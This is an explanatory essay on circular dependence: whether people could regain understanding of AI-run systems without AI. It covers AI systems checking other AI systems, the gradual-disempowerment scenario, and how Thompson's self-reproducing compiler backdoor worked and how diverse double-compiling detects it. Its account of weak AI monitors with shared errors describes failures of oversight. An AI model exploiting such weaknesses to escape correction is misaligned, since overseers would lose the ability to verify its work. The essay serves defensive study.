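# Needing an automated system in order to understand it again

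## The argument that rebuilding understanding of AI-run systems would need AI

Bootstrapping dependence means needing a system, or the things it produces, in order to rebuild, repair, check or understand that same system. Engineers have dealt with it for decades. Programmers write compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, in languages that themselves need a compiler. Chip factories need chips to operate, and many power stations cannot start without electricity from somewhere else. In artificial intelligence, the concern is about understanding. Companies and governments are handing work to AI systems, AI laboratories already report relying on their own models to write and check code, and researchers who study how AI models work internally now often use other AI models to do so. If people no longer understand how the systems around them work, the obvious way to relearn it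 is to ask an AI. Some writers suspect that this would make the loss of understanding very hard to undo, perhaps permanent.

People would lose the ability to explain why a system behaves as it does, to predict what it will do, and to change it on purpose. They need much less understanding to operate it. Someone can run a plant for years from a checklist and still not know what to do when something happens that the checklist does not cover. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Emmanuel Jeannot (2026), of the French research institute Inria, gives the example of chess grandmasters, who cannot always explain why an engine prefers one move to another but trust the move because the engine wins.

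*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) defines understanding in much the same way, as an accurate and connected grasp of a subject that is good enough to reason with and to revise. Giving a correct answer, feeling confident or finding an explanation clear does not demonstrate it. The paper also defines understanding for groups. A community understands something when its members hold complementary pieces of it, can find and combine the right expertise, can examine their disagreements, and can renew all this as people leave. Storing an answer that nobody can connect to anything else does not count as understanding.

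Under the group definition, understanding is not lost just because no single person comprehends a whole system. No single person has ever comprehended the world economy or a modern airliner. Understanding would be lost if people's partial knowledge no longer combined to cover the whole. The definition also makes it harder to claim that understanding has been recovered, since a society that restarted its machines from stored instructions would have restored their operation but possibly no understanding of them.

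### The premises, and who holds them

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Systems that AI runs outgrow what people can comprehend unaided.
2. The tools good enough to study those systems are AI systems too.
3. People cannot run those tools, trust their output or replace them without the very systems they no longer comprehend.
4. So comprehension, once people lose it, stays lost.

The first two premises imply only dependence on a tool, which is ordinary. People need microscopes to see bacteria, yet nobody concludes that bacteria are beyond human comprehension. The conclusion's claim of permanence rests entirely on premise 3, which gets the least attention.

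*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is a standard source for the claim that AI-run systems could outgrow people's ability to understand them. It describes how humanity could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI becomes the more competitive option for one task after another. In the worst version of its economic scenario, markets move too fast for human participants and the AI-driven economy might exceed human comprehension, leaving people unable to make informed decisions or regulate. The paper also suggests that important parts of culture could require AI mediation, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Its discussion of government comes close to the argument that people would need AI to understand AI-run systems again. It suggests that AI decisions may be too complex for people to review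 meaningfully, and that any review that does happen may rely on more AI.

Kulveit and colleagues write that humanity could end up in a position from which recovery is impossible, but they do not argue that this would happen because rebuilding understanding needs AI. They mean disempowerment in general, and the mechanism is lost leverage. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state that needs none of these can ignore people, however well informed they are. People could therefore lose influence without losing understanding. For example, a population could know exactly how to change the software that runs its tax office and have no say over whether anyone does. Kulveit and colleagues also propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people, which suggests that they think policy can protect comprehension,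 at least before it is lost.

Jeannot comes closest to making the whole argument, but its parts are spread across the essay, which is about science in which AI agents propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyze results while researchers supervise. Jeannot argues that if AI generates the theories, people may have models that predict experiments superbly but that no human can understand. They might then need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them, a dependency with "no obvious exit". Elsewhere, Jeannot argues that if an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions hire fewer students, and the people who could have ended this dependency disappear as the expertise needed to evaluate and correct the AI is lost. Jeannot also asks who evaluates the AI systems that check the work of other AI systems.

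Those passages together contain most of the four premises, but Jeannot never combines them. The phrase "no obvious exit", in a sentence hedged with "might", is also much weaker than "no exit". The essay relies mostly on analogies with chess engines and with craft skills that vanished during industrialization. It gives no example of a scientific field that lost understanding of its own results, tried to regain it and failed.

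The full circle is found only in fiction. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, light, music and conversation. Its designers left full directions, and their successors each mastered a portion of them. The better anyone knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbor's, until nobody "understood the monster as a whole". By the group definition of understanding, that alone need not have been fatal, but the society collapses because the portions no longer connect. When the music develops a gasping noise, the listener Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which forwards complaints to the Central Committee. The Central Committee accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. Later, beds fail to appear worldwide, the committee admits that the Mending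 Apparatus itself needs repair, and a famous lecturer advises everyone to wait patiently until it recovers.

Of these three works, only the short story shows people who would need the system in order to understand it again, and it is an illustration, not evidence. Even in Forster's story, some people survive outside the Machine. Vashti's son Kuno has met men and women living on the surface, which everyone underground believes to be uninhabitable, and he dies convinced that they will never start the Machine again. They do not regain an understanding of the Machine, and they have no use for it. The four premises leave out this possibility that people can give a system up.

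Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them slide toward catastrophe without organizing, panicking, voting or going on strike. Jedlička argues that real societies interpret what is happening to them and push back, so the path may branch or reverse. Jedlička makes the same objection to a 2025 paper by Krook, which predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy rather than of understanding.

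This objection seems right. A hospital or ministry that notices it is losing its understanding of its own software can pay to keep some people who still understand it. But the objection is about how a society loses that understanding, while premise 3 is about how it could regain it. A society could resist the loss for decades, fail anyway, and then face exactly the problem the argument describes.

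### Three ways for the circle to close

"Run, trust or replace" packs three different troubles into one premise, and they have different cures.

In an availability loop, the repair tool stops working when the system stops. For example, the instructions for fixing a home internet connection may be available only online. A phone on another network or a printed copy solves the problem. Forster's Mending Apparatus is in an availability loop because it is part of the Machine and fails with it. For AI, the problem is mostly about where models run and how people access them. The loop exists if the only model that can explain a failed system runs in the same data centers, behind the same logins, as that system. It can be avoided if somebody keeps a copy of a capable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without its developer, on a machine elsewhere.

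In a skill loop, people can no longer do the work without the tool, and they learn the work only by using the tool. For example, a driver who has followed spoken directions since her first lesson might cross the city a thousand times and still be unable to draw a map of it, because each trip teaches her to follow directions. Jeannot's shrinking supply of scientists is a skill loop on the scale of a profession. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill once they expect machines to take it over, so the skill can start to disappear before machines are any good at it.

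The strength of the skill loop is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and others in which people who had unrestricted help from AI performed worse once they had to work alone, and another from the same year, by Kestin and others, in which a structured AI tutor improved learning. They warn against generalizing from either study, since each covers particular people doing particular tasks. Still, the tutoring result suggests that the loop doesn't close by itself. AI can leave people dependent on it or able to work without it, depending on how someone sets it up. The second half of the definition is also hard to meet, because people can learn from textbooks, from each other and from taking things apart, though usually slowly and at some expense.

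In a trust loop, people can check a tool's output only by using the same tool. Philosophers identified this problem well before AI researchers did.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver named Roxanne who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. It does work, but she has no reason to believe or doubt that it does. Titelbaum sets out her reasoning in *Tell Me You Love Me*. The gauge reads "F", so she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge therefore matches the tank on this occasion. The next day it reads half, so she concludes that the tank is half full and notes another match. After many days she has a perfect record of matches, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

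Vogel aimed the story at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified exactly when a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable and the gauge happens to be reliable too, so under the theory each step of her reasoning is justified, including a conclusion she has done nothing to check. Titelbaum shows that the problem doesn't depend on generalizing from many matches. If Roxanne knows in advance that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, a single glance is enough to "prove" that it is always right.

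The natural advice to Roxanne is to check her fuel gauge against something independent, such as a dipstick. Titelbaum points out that philosophers who give this advice rarely explain what makes the dipstick independent. He adds that circularity cannot be the whole problem, since people trust their eyes partly because of what they have seen in the past. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory strict enough to rule out Roxanne's reasoning leads to skepticism. If he is right, a blanket ban on using a source to help check itself would rule out far more than using AI to check AI.

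Titelbaum's own diagnosis is that Roxanne has arranged a "no-lose investigation". An investigation of a claim is no-lose when the investigator starts without justification for the claim, but knows in advance that nothing she finds will justify the opposite and that she will gain justification for the claim if it is true. Titelbaum argues that no sound theory of evidence should allow this, apart from some odd cases involving memory loss and the like, because an inquiry that cannot undermine a claim cannot support it either.

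In a companion story, a king hears that a visiting jester is a great seducer. He orders the jester to recount his real conquests if the rumor is true, and to invent convincing ones if it is not. The jester talks all evening, and every word is true, but the king learns nothing about the rumor. Anyone who gets explanations from an AI model that is equally fluent whether or not it has the right answer has the same problem.

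Twenty years before Vogel posed the problem, the philosopher of science Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that scientists may use a theory to interpret the observations that test it, as long as those observations could have gone against it. He called this bootstrapping. Douven and Kelp later drew on that discussion in *Proper bootstrapping* to answer Vogel-style arguments.

Rosenkrantz's *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* goes through Glymour's best example in detail. It concerns the astronomical hypothesis that planets farther from the center of motion take longer to go around. In Copernicus's theory, with the sun at the center, the observed positions of the planets fix their relative distances. Venus strays farther from the sun in the sky than Mercury does, so its orbit must be larger. The hypothesis then predicts that Venus takes longer to circle the sun, and therefore that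 more time passes between its successive alignments with the earth and the sun. Observation agrees. If Mercury had shown the longer interval, the same theory, applied the same way, would have produced a counterexample. In Ptolemy's theory, with the earth at the center, observations do not fix the sizes of the orbits. Ptolemaic astronomers assumed the hypothesis to work out the order of the planets, so they could never test it.

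Rosenkrantz turns Glymour's demands into two conditions on probabilities. Let h be the hypothesis, T the background theory and e the evidence. Then e confirms h relative to T when

P(e | h, T) = 1 and P(e | T) < 1.

The two conditions are that the hypothesis and the theory together guarantee the evidence, and that the theory alone does not. Roxanne's case fails the second. Her evidence is that the reading matched, but her method would have led her to record a match whatever was in the tank. The probability of a match is therefore 1 with or without the hypothesis, so by Bayes's rule her confidence in the gauge should not change.

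In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, Glymour conceded that his formal definition was untenable because of counterexamples by David Christensen, and left open whether the fault lay in the details or in the whole idea. He later stopped allowing a hypothesis to serve as an assumption in its own test. The requirement that a check be able to fail, which is the part of his account that matters for AI, survived.

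A workable definition of an independent check is a test that could have come out negative and does not rest wholly on the system under test. Under this definition, the trust loop is a matter of degree. Suppose a second AI model checks the results of another and approves 95 percent of the correct ones. If the two models learned from the same data and share the same mistakes, the checker may also approve 90 percent of the wrong ones. Its approval then multiplies the odds that a result is correct by 95/90, or about 1.06. If it approves only 5 percent of the wrong ones, the multiplier is 19. An AI checker can therefore be nearly worthless or very good, depending on how often it makes the same errors as the model it checks.

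Jeannot remarks that replication by AI systems with a shared architecture yields only "an echo". In Jeannot's account, science catches mistakes because the people who produce results and the people who check them have different equipment, training and incentives, so their errors seldom coincide. When agents built on the same models generate the hypothesis, design the experiment, analyze the data and validate the outcome, no step is independent of a bias that enters early. Worse, a flawed result can enter the training data of the next generation of models, so the rate of wrongful approvals may rise over time. These are reasons to worry about pipelines built this way, but they do not show that no AI system can usefully check another.

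Comprehension has an advantage here that Roxanne lacks, because two of comprehension's three parts, predicting and changing, are themselves tests. If an AI model's explanation is that a certain input causes a fault, people can remove the input and see whether the fault goes away, so they can notice a wrong explanation without having to trust the model. The advantage shrinks when they can observe the result only through another AI system. Jeannot raises this worry at the end of the discussion of errors, asking who still reads the detector signal or looks at the patient.

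### A test for whether the circle blocks recovery

None of the loops shows by itself that recovery is impossible. To test that, one can list everything available from outside the loop, add whatever can be made from the things on the list, and repeat until nothing new appears. Recovery is possible only if the final list includes the target. A seed is anything outside the loop from which rebuilding can start, such as a small program, a surviving copy, a hydroelectric plant or a trained person.

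Suppose a city's water supply is run by AI control software that nobody understands. The software fails, the water stops, and restarting the supply requires understanding the software. That takes both engineers and an AI model that can analyze the software, and the engineers can learn the job only from the model. The model runs in the city's data center, which needs water for cooling. Understanding the software therefore depends on the water supply, which can't restart until someone understands the software.

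| Item | What it takes | With no seed | With one air-cooled data center elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Water supply | Never | On the list at the start |
| Explainer | Data center | Never | Round 1 |
| Engineers | Explainer | Never | Round 2 |
| Comprehension of the software | Engineers and explainer | Never | Round 3 |
| Water supply | Comprehension of the software | Never | Round 4 |

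With no seed, the list starts empty and stays empty, because every item needs another one first. If the seed is one air-cooled data center in another town, the procedure unlocks every item in four rounds.

Not every seed works, though. Suppose the city has no outside data center but finds a group of retired engineers who know the software. Under these rules, nothing else can be added to the list after the engineers, because comprehension still requires the explainer, the explainer requires the data center, and the data center requires water.

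Most people will object that the engineers would manage by digging out old drawings and tracing the code by hand, even if it took two years instead of two weeks. They probably would, in which case the table is wrong because it omits a second way of producing comprehension. If a row for "engineers and old drawings" is added, the retired engineers are a seed after all. Someone might also open the valves by hand, which would restore the water, and with it the data center, before anyone understood anything. Such lists tend to record how people do things now and omit the slow, expensive and embarrassing methods they would use if they had to.

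This also shows that premise 3 is a strong claim. A circle blocks recovery only if every way of making each item requires another item in the circle, and nobody outside has any of the items. One working copy in the right place, or one forgotten method, breaks the circle. Showing that AI will produce such a circle would require ruling out all the alternatives, which neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Jeannot attempts.

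The procedure doesn't account for how long a route takes, so it treats one that takes an afternoon and one that takes forty years as equally good, even though a city without water can't wait forty years. It also doesn't test whether the items are reliable, so an explainer that is available but wrong is listed like any other. The fix for this second problem is to list "an explanation that has passed an independent check" as a separate item and ask what it would take to make one.

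The list of resources outside the system also changes over time, as engineers retire and die, drawings are thrown away, and old machines stop working. In *The Machine Stops*, the Central Committee abolishes respirators, which people need to visit the surface. Hardly anyone minds, because advanced thinkers have long considered such visits vulgar and unproductive of ideas. When the Machine finally fails, the doors of the rooms still open because they hang on plain hinges with no connection to the power station, and some of the people who reach the tunnels shout for respirators.

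## Compilers that compile themselves

Programmers have dealt with circular dependence in compilers for about fifty years and have documented most of what they tried. Programmers write source code, which people can read, but a processor runs an executable, a long string of numbers that hardly anybody can read. A compiler translates source code into an executable, and because a compiler is itself a program, somebody has to compile it too. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls an executable corrupted if it does not behave as its supposed source code specifies, whether or not anyone intended the mismatch.

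Many compilers are self-hosting, meaning they are written in the language they compile. The Go compiler, for example, is written in Go. Processors can't run its source code directly, so someone who has only the source code needs a working Go compiler to translate it, normally a copy of an earlier version.

The first compiler for any language therefore has to come from outside the language. The earliest compiler writers had no compilers, so they wrote in assembly language, whose instructions correspond closely to the processor's own. John Backus's team at IBM wrote the first Fortran compiler that way in the 1950s. Designers of later languages could use an existing compiler. Russ Cox, who worked on Go, describes how Go did this in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023). Go's developers wrote the compiler in C up to version 1.4. Version 1.4 compiles version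 1.5, which compiles version 1.6, and so on, so anyone with a C compiler can build each version in turn up to the current release.

Go's developers deliberately keep that route open. Once a compiler can compile itself, nobody has an everyday reason to keep the original one working. Its developers also start using the language's new features in the compiler's source code, which older versions then can't compile.

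### A change with no trace in the source code

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) is the published version of a Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. It explains in three stages how a compiler's executable can contain something that its source code does not.

Thompson starts with an old programmers' game of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program is possible and can carry any amount of extra material along with it.

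The next stage describes a harmless kind of inheritance between compilers. C programmers write \n for a new line, and the C compiler's source code in effect says "on reading \n, produce \n". This circular definition works because the compiler that translates it already has the right number built in. If a programmer tries to add \v for a vertical tab in the same way, the existing compiler rejects the new source code because \v is not yet legal C. So the programmer first writes 11, the code for a vertical tab, compiles that, installs the result, and then replaces the 11 with \v. From then on the number 11 appears nowhere in the source code, but each compiler executable builds it into the next.

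Thompson's last stage uses the same method for something harmful. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own. Anybody reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that used the trick from the self-printing program to put both changes into the new copy whenever the compiler compiled itself. He compiled this version once, installed the executable, and restored the original source code. Every compiler that anyone later built from the clean source code still had both changes.

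This is a trust loop. Reading the source code doesn't reveal the backdoor, which exists only in the compiled compiler, and recompiling doesn't remove it, because the only compiler available puts it back. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and noted that he could have targeted an assembler or a processor's microcode instead.

Thompson had done it in about 1975. In 2023 Cox asked him for the code, which was 99 lines long plus a short script, and ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period. An unmodified compiler turned the compiler's clean source code into an executable of 10,724 bytes, while Thompson's version produced one of 12,918 bytes from the same source.

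The group at Bell Labs that Thompson induced to copy his compiler eventually got rid of it. Cox writes that they noticed the compiler growing slightly each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in Thompson's code. They played with it until the copying mechanism broke, which left them with a clean compiler. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, quotes Thompson as unsure whether they ever realized what had been going on. So they seem to have escaped a trust loop by luck, without understanding it.

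### Checking a compiler with an unrelated one

Compiler developers already had a test that can catch careless versions of this attack. The compiler compiles its own source code, the result compiles it again, and the developers check that successive copies are identical. GCC, the GNU project's widely used compiler, is routinely tested this way, and the test finds many accidental errors. It would also have caught the compiler that kept growing at Bell Labs, since successive copies were not identical. But the corrected code that Cox ran doesn't have that bug, and a compiler that copies its hidden changes exactly will pass. Like Roxanne with her fuel gauge, developers facing such a careful attacker would get matches whether or not the compiler had been altered.

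Wheeler's alternative, diverse double-compiling, develops an idea that the programmer Henry Spencer posted in 1998. In the simplest case, someone has a suspect executable, A, and the source code, s, which should produce A when the compiler compiles itself. The test also needs an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Compile s with T. Call the result stage1.
2. Compile s again, this time with stage1. Call the result stage2.
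3. Compare stage2 with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) means the executable that comes from compiling s with compiler X, the test is whether

c(s, c(s, T)) = A.

The executable stage1 will almost certainly differ from A, because T translates code in its own way. People often misunderstand the method here, and Wheeler complains that his explanation doesn't sink in. He assumes that two faithful translations of one program *behave* the same, not that the executables are identical. For example, two compilers will turn a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different executables, but both will print 4. Here the program is a compiler, so its output is another executable. Since stage1 and A are both translations of s, they should produce identical output when they compile s.

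If A has a hidden change, it will reproduce the change when it compiles s. But stage2 lacks the change, because neither s nor T contained it, so the comparison fails. This check is therefore independent, unlike the developers' usual test. If an older version of the compiler built A, the tester compiles the older version's source code in step 1 and s in step 2, and the same reasoning applies.

Wheeler proved the method correct in formal logic, with software checking the proof, and applied it to four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberately planted self-copying change. The proof depends on assumptions, of course:

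- T must be able to compile the source code, and must give the language the same meaning that the compiler's developers relied on. A Java compiler is no use for checking a compiler written in C.
- The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.
- The tester needs genuine copies of s and A, and a computer and a comparison program that do not interfere with the result.
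- T must not contain a hidden change that affects this particular job.

A mismatch therefore proves only that something on the list is false, not that there was an attack. Often the cause is a date or a file name that the compiler writes into its output. When Cox compared two copies of Thompson's altered compiler, they differed at first only because their source files had different names.

The test requires much less than complete trust in T. T can be slow, lack most features and have bugs in parts that the test doesn't use. It can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect how it compiles s. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways without knowing which compiler the tester will pick as T. The tester can pick T after the attack, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a small one for the purpose. A small compiler is also much easier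 to verify, like the small proof checkers that mathematicians use.

The strength of the evidence depends on how unrelated T is to A. An uncorrupted compiler passes almost every time if the other assumptions hold. Suppose a corrupted compiler has one chance in a thousand of passing because T happens to have the same hidden change. Then a match makes the odds that A is uncorrupted about 1,000 times higher. Nobody knows the true chance, and it rises as the compilers become more alike. Wheeler describes what he believes was the first public use of the method by anyone else, on Mes, a small C compiler. Its developers got bit-for-bit identical results on three Linux distributions, using three major versions of GCC, and later with another compiler, TinyCC. Wheeler noted that the first three tests added only limited confidence because they all used GCC and shared many other components.

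A well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson seems to undermine all this. Programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Wheeler replies that his method looks for an elaborate, deliberate change, which two compilers would hardly ever acquire by accident. He admits that two compilers could have the same accidental bug and that the test would miss it. His reply is good for compilers but would be weaker for AI models that check each other.

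If a compiler passes the test, people can find out what it does by reading its source code, but somebody still has to read it. In Wheeler's words, his method turns "an intractable challenge into a normal review process". In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled. Wheeler says his method would not typically detect that sort of thing.

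### From 357 bytes to 22,000 packages

Diverse double-compiling needs another working compiler, which itself had to be built somehow. A more radical approach is to build everything from a program so small that a person can check it by hand. The volunteers behind GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software that is also a complete Linux distribution, did this for their distribution. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a collection of more than 22,000 packages, all built up from a 357-byte program.

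That program is called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a file, skips any comments, and writes the corresponding bytes. One line of its source code consists of the digits 58 and a comment that this instruction fetches the number of arguments. Each pair of digits stands for exactly one byte, so a patient person can compare the whole executable with its annotated source code. Guix therefore treats the executable itself as source code. Hex0 is also self-hosting, meaning that it can produce its own executable from its source file.

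From there the tools get gradually more capable:

1. The hex0 program builds hex1, and a few more small steps lead through hex2 and M0 to M2-Planet, which compiles a very simple version of C.
2. M2-Planet builds Mes, which consists of an interpreter for the language Scheme, in about 5,000 lines of simple C, and a C compiler in Scheme.
3. Mes compiles a modified version of TinyCC.
4. TinyCC leads to GCC 2.95.3, a version so old that the developers call it "vintage", and then to later versions of GCC.
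5. GCC builds the rest of the system.

Guix's seed, meaning the executables that the developers had to take on trust, shrank to 357 bytes in three reductions.

| Date | Ready-made executables at the start | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | GCC, the C library, a shell, basic utilities and Guile | About 250 MB |
| 2019 | Mes and its tools, a shell, basic utilities and Guile | About 120 to 130 MB |
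| 2020 | Mes and its tools, and Guile | About half the 2019 size |
| 2023 | The hex0 program, with Guile to run the builds | 357 bytes, plus about 25 MB |

For comparison, Guix estimated at the time of the first reduction that Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, relied on about 550 MB.

That first reduction started from a simple Lisp interpreter and took three years. Mes initially took five hours to compile TinyCC, but the developers eventually cut that to about eight minutes. Then they had to find old versions of the GNU tools that would work together. They tried ten versions of GCC, eleven of the C library and fifteen of a set of supporting tools, or 1,650 possible combinations. Newer versions fixed bugs but needed more software to build. Since 2013, for instance, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, which most people would get from GCC itself.

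According to the 2023 announcement, developers of the GNU tools had already worked out much of this in the early 1990s, but people had since forgotten a lot of the practice. So some skill was lost here as well, and the volunteers recovered it by experiment. The project's chat channel grew from two people to about a hundred in six years, and the NLnet Foundation paid for some of the work. People had once considered a full-source bootstrap impossible, according to the announcement.

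Several things remain outside it. Guile, the 25 MB Scheme interpreter in the last row of the table, still runs the early builds, and the builds need a running Linux kernel. In a developers' chat in January 2026, a contributor to NixOS, another distribution with this kind of bootstrap, listed four things theirs still took on trust: the hardware and its firmware, a running kernel, the software that carries out the builds, and the small binary seed (*Nixpkgs Stdenv*, 2026). The contributor added that the live-bootstrap project could take care of the kernel and the build software.

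Nobody has an equivalent answer for hardware. Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could work for chips in principle, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, and chip makers often can't legally find out what is supposed to be on parts of their own chips. He mentions an X-ray technique that might one day show a chip's whole layout without destroying it.

### Languages with no route from source

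Quite a few languages have compilers that their developers can no longer build from source code alone, or never could. If circular dependence ever made recovery impossible for compilers, these languages would be the place to find an example.

Java's compiler is written in Java and runs on a virtual machine that needs a library also written in Java. Zakaria (2026), in *Nix finally has a source-bootstrapped OpenJDK*, explains that no actively maintained Java development kit can be built without another one, so most distributions download one. Guix's developers got around this by reviving abandoned software. They started with Jikes, an old Java compiler written in C++, and used it to compile an old free version of the Java library. With that library they could run a virtual machine written in C, and then more Java tools, which eventually let them build OpenJDK 7. From version 9 onwards, each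 version builds the next. In July 2026 Zakaria used their work to build version 25 for the Nix package manager. This takes nineteen complete builds of the development kit and 876 build recipes needed only for the bootstrap. The usual method needs two recipes, one of which fetches the download.

Kotlin, a language from the company JetBrains, is only part of the way there. Its compiler is written largely in Kotlin, and so is part of Gradle, the tool that builds it. In *Bootstrapping Kotlin from scratch*, Bourg (2021) went back to October 2013 to find the last version with no Kotlin in its source code. He used that version to compile later ones until it failed, then switched to the newest compiler he had built and carried on.

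Most of Bourg's difficulties came from missing records. Kotlin depends on a large JetBrains code library, and nobody had labeled the old releases of it that he needed. The library contained a modified version of somebody else's software, and the archived source code for the modifications was incomplete and would not compile. Bourg worked out what the crucial missing change did and found it in a later version. He worked around other problems by deleting a function that caused an error he could not explain, commenting out a line, and turning off a check on the compiled code. Then he reached an error that stopped him and wrote, "I have no idea how to fix this."

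Bourg did get past it. Two years later, he reported in a follow-up message that the chain now reached Kotlin 1.0.0 in 55 steps, with help from Julien Lepiller of the Guix project (Bourg, 2023). Those steps produce a working compiler, but Bourg relied on workarounds, so there may be nobody who understands why each of the old versions failed.

Kotlin 1.0.0 dates from February 2016, and Bourg and Lepiller, in *kotlin bootstrapping*, list no later version. Gentoo is a distribution known for compiling software from source, but its installation recipe, *kotlin-bin-2.3.20.ebuild* (2026), downloads JetBrains' ready-made compiler and compiles nothing. At Debian, Plissonneau Duquène (2025), in *kotlin2 in Debian*, reported that his build of Kotlin 2 got to 54 percent and then failed, mostly because of outdated or missing dependencies. He also described a circular dependency in which Gradle needs Kotlin,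 and Kotlin needs Gradle and JetBrains' IntelliJ software. IntelliJ needs Kotlin and another build tool, Bazel, which needs an earlier Bazel. He planned to write some basic build scripts for an old version of Gradle, a tedious but straightforward task.

The main compiler for Haskell, GHC, has no complete chain. Breitner writes in *More thoughts on a bootstrappable GHC* that "In order to build GHC, you need GHC", and considers a 2017 attempt by a developer known as rekado the most promising. In *Bootstrapping Haskell* (2017), rekado considers Hugs, a Haskell interpreter written in C, but Hugs can't handle modules that refer to each other in a circle, which even the earliest versions of GHC have. Rekado also considers nhc98, a compiler that is itself written in Haskell and works only on 32-bit machines. GHC and nhc98 both come with C code generated by a compiler, but rekado thought that relying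 on it was almost as bad as relying on somebody else's executable, presumably because people can't realistically review it.

Bootstrapping GHC doesn't sound impossible, since the obstacles Haskell developers describe are missing features and a lack of labor. One participant in a Haskell forum discussion, *What’s needed to bootstrap GHC with hugs?*, confirms that GHC still has no bootstrappable build, but guesses that adding the missing feature to Hugs wouldn't be too hard. Another suggests going through MicroHs, a newer and smaller Haskell compiler that needs only a C compiler and a generated file that comes with it. Breitner mentions that somebody has proposed the first steps of a GHC chain for Nix. These are still only plans, and the developers may be underestimating the work.

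Other languages look similar. *Bootstrapping*, a programmer's running list of problem cases, describes a route for the language Zig that goes through more than 53 intermediate versions and calls it impractical. The list also shows that judgments of impossibility can become outdated. It called building Mono, a free version of Microsoft's .NET, from source "nearly impossible", and later added that someone had done it in 2024. It says that no route is possible for TypeScript, because even the first published version of the compiler was written in TypeScript. Its next update reports that TypeScript's developers are moving the compiler to Go, which should provide a route. Dart has no documented route. In a discussion of Scala, *A semi-automatic way to make the Scala compiler bootstrappable?*, one participant objects to two proposals because they sound "very laborious and expensive".

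Little work goes into the missing chains because hardly anyone needs them. Working copies of GHC and Kotlin are widely available. When Debian's developers want GHC on a new type of processor, they use an existing GHC on another machine to produce it, as Debian Wiki's *Bootstrapping GHC for a new architecture* describes. The missing chains matter mainly to people who worry about hidden changes like Thompson's, most of whom are volunteers. In a Guix developers' chat (*IRC channel logs*, 2024), one of them remarked that a version of a language can always become impossible to bootstrap, and "then someone has a bunch of work to do to fix that".

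While looking for their routes, all of these people had working compilers and could download old source code, which might not be possible after a real disaster. Nobody has had to rebuild a major compiler after every working copy had disappeared. Bourg's experience also suggests that old source code wouldn't remain available indefinitely. Some of the code he needed was already missing, even though the Kotlin release he started from was less than eight years old and its developers were still in business.

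## Chip factories that need chips

Anyone who rebuilds a compiler still needs a computer to run it on, and computers contain chips. Nobody now makes chips commercially without using other chips. Engineers lay out a new chip with software that runs on existing ones. A factory then builds the chip up in layers on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines, which project patterns of light, and other machines that etch, coat and inspect. A wafer goes through more than 3,000 steps before it leaves the factory, according to *Meeting the challenge of the global chip shortage through collaboration*, which Timings (2021) wrote for the Dutch lithography company ASML.

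The machines that make chips also contain chips. According to *Chipping in for equipment suppliers*, a paper from the industry trade association SEMI, a wafer-processing machine needs about 100 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that the buyer can configure after manufacture. This is an availability loop, because if every chip in the world failed at once, the machines for making new ones would fail too.

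### A processor drawn in colored pencil

The first chips must have been made without the help of other chips, and the engineers behind one famous chip, the Intel 4004, wrote down how they designed it. Intel announced the 4004, a processor with about 2,300 transistors, in November 1971. It began as part of a set of chips for a Japanese calculator company. Federico Faggin, who led the design, could have used a mainframe computer through a teletype that printed ten characters a second. But as Faggin, Hoff and colleagues recall, Intel discouraged him because of the cost, so he did most of the circuit design with a slide rule and graphs of how transistors behaved.

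Three draftsmen then drew the layout in colored pencil on mylar, a plastic film, at 500 times actual size. The chip measured 3 by 4 millimeters, so the drawing must have been about 1.5 by 2 meters. It showed all six layers on top of each other. To separate them, workers placed a sheet of red film over the drawing for each layer, cut out that layer's shapes and peeled off the excess. A camera reduced each sheet to ten times the chip's size. A second optical step shrank the image again and repeated it across the mask that the factory used to pattern its wafers.

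Faggin received the first 4004 wafers at the end of December 1970, less than nine months after he started, and found that none of them worked. Within half an hour he had worked out that the factory had left out a masking step. The next batch, in January, worked except for two minor bugs.

Faggin then used a 4004 to control the machine that tested 4004s in production, because he wanted to persuade Intel's managers that the chip was good for more than calculators. Processors were therefore being used to make more processors almost as soon as they existed, although Faggin didn't have to build the tester that way.

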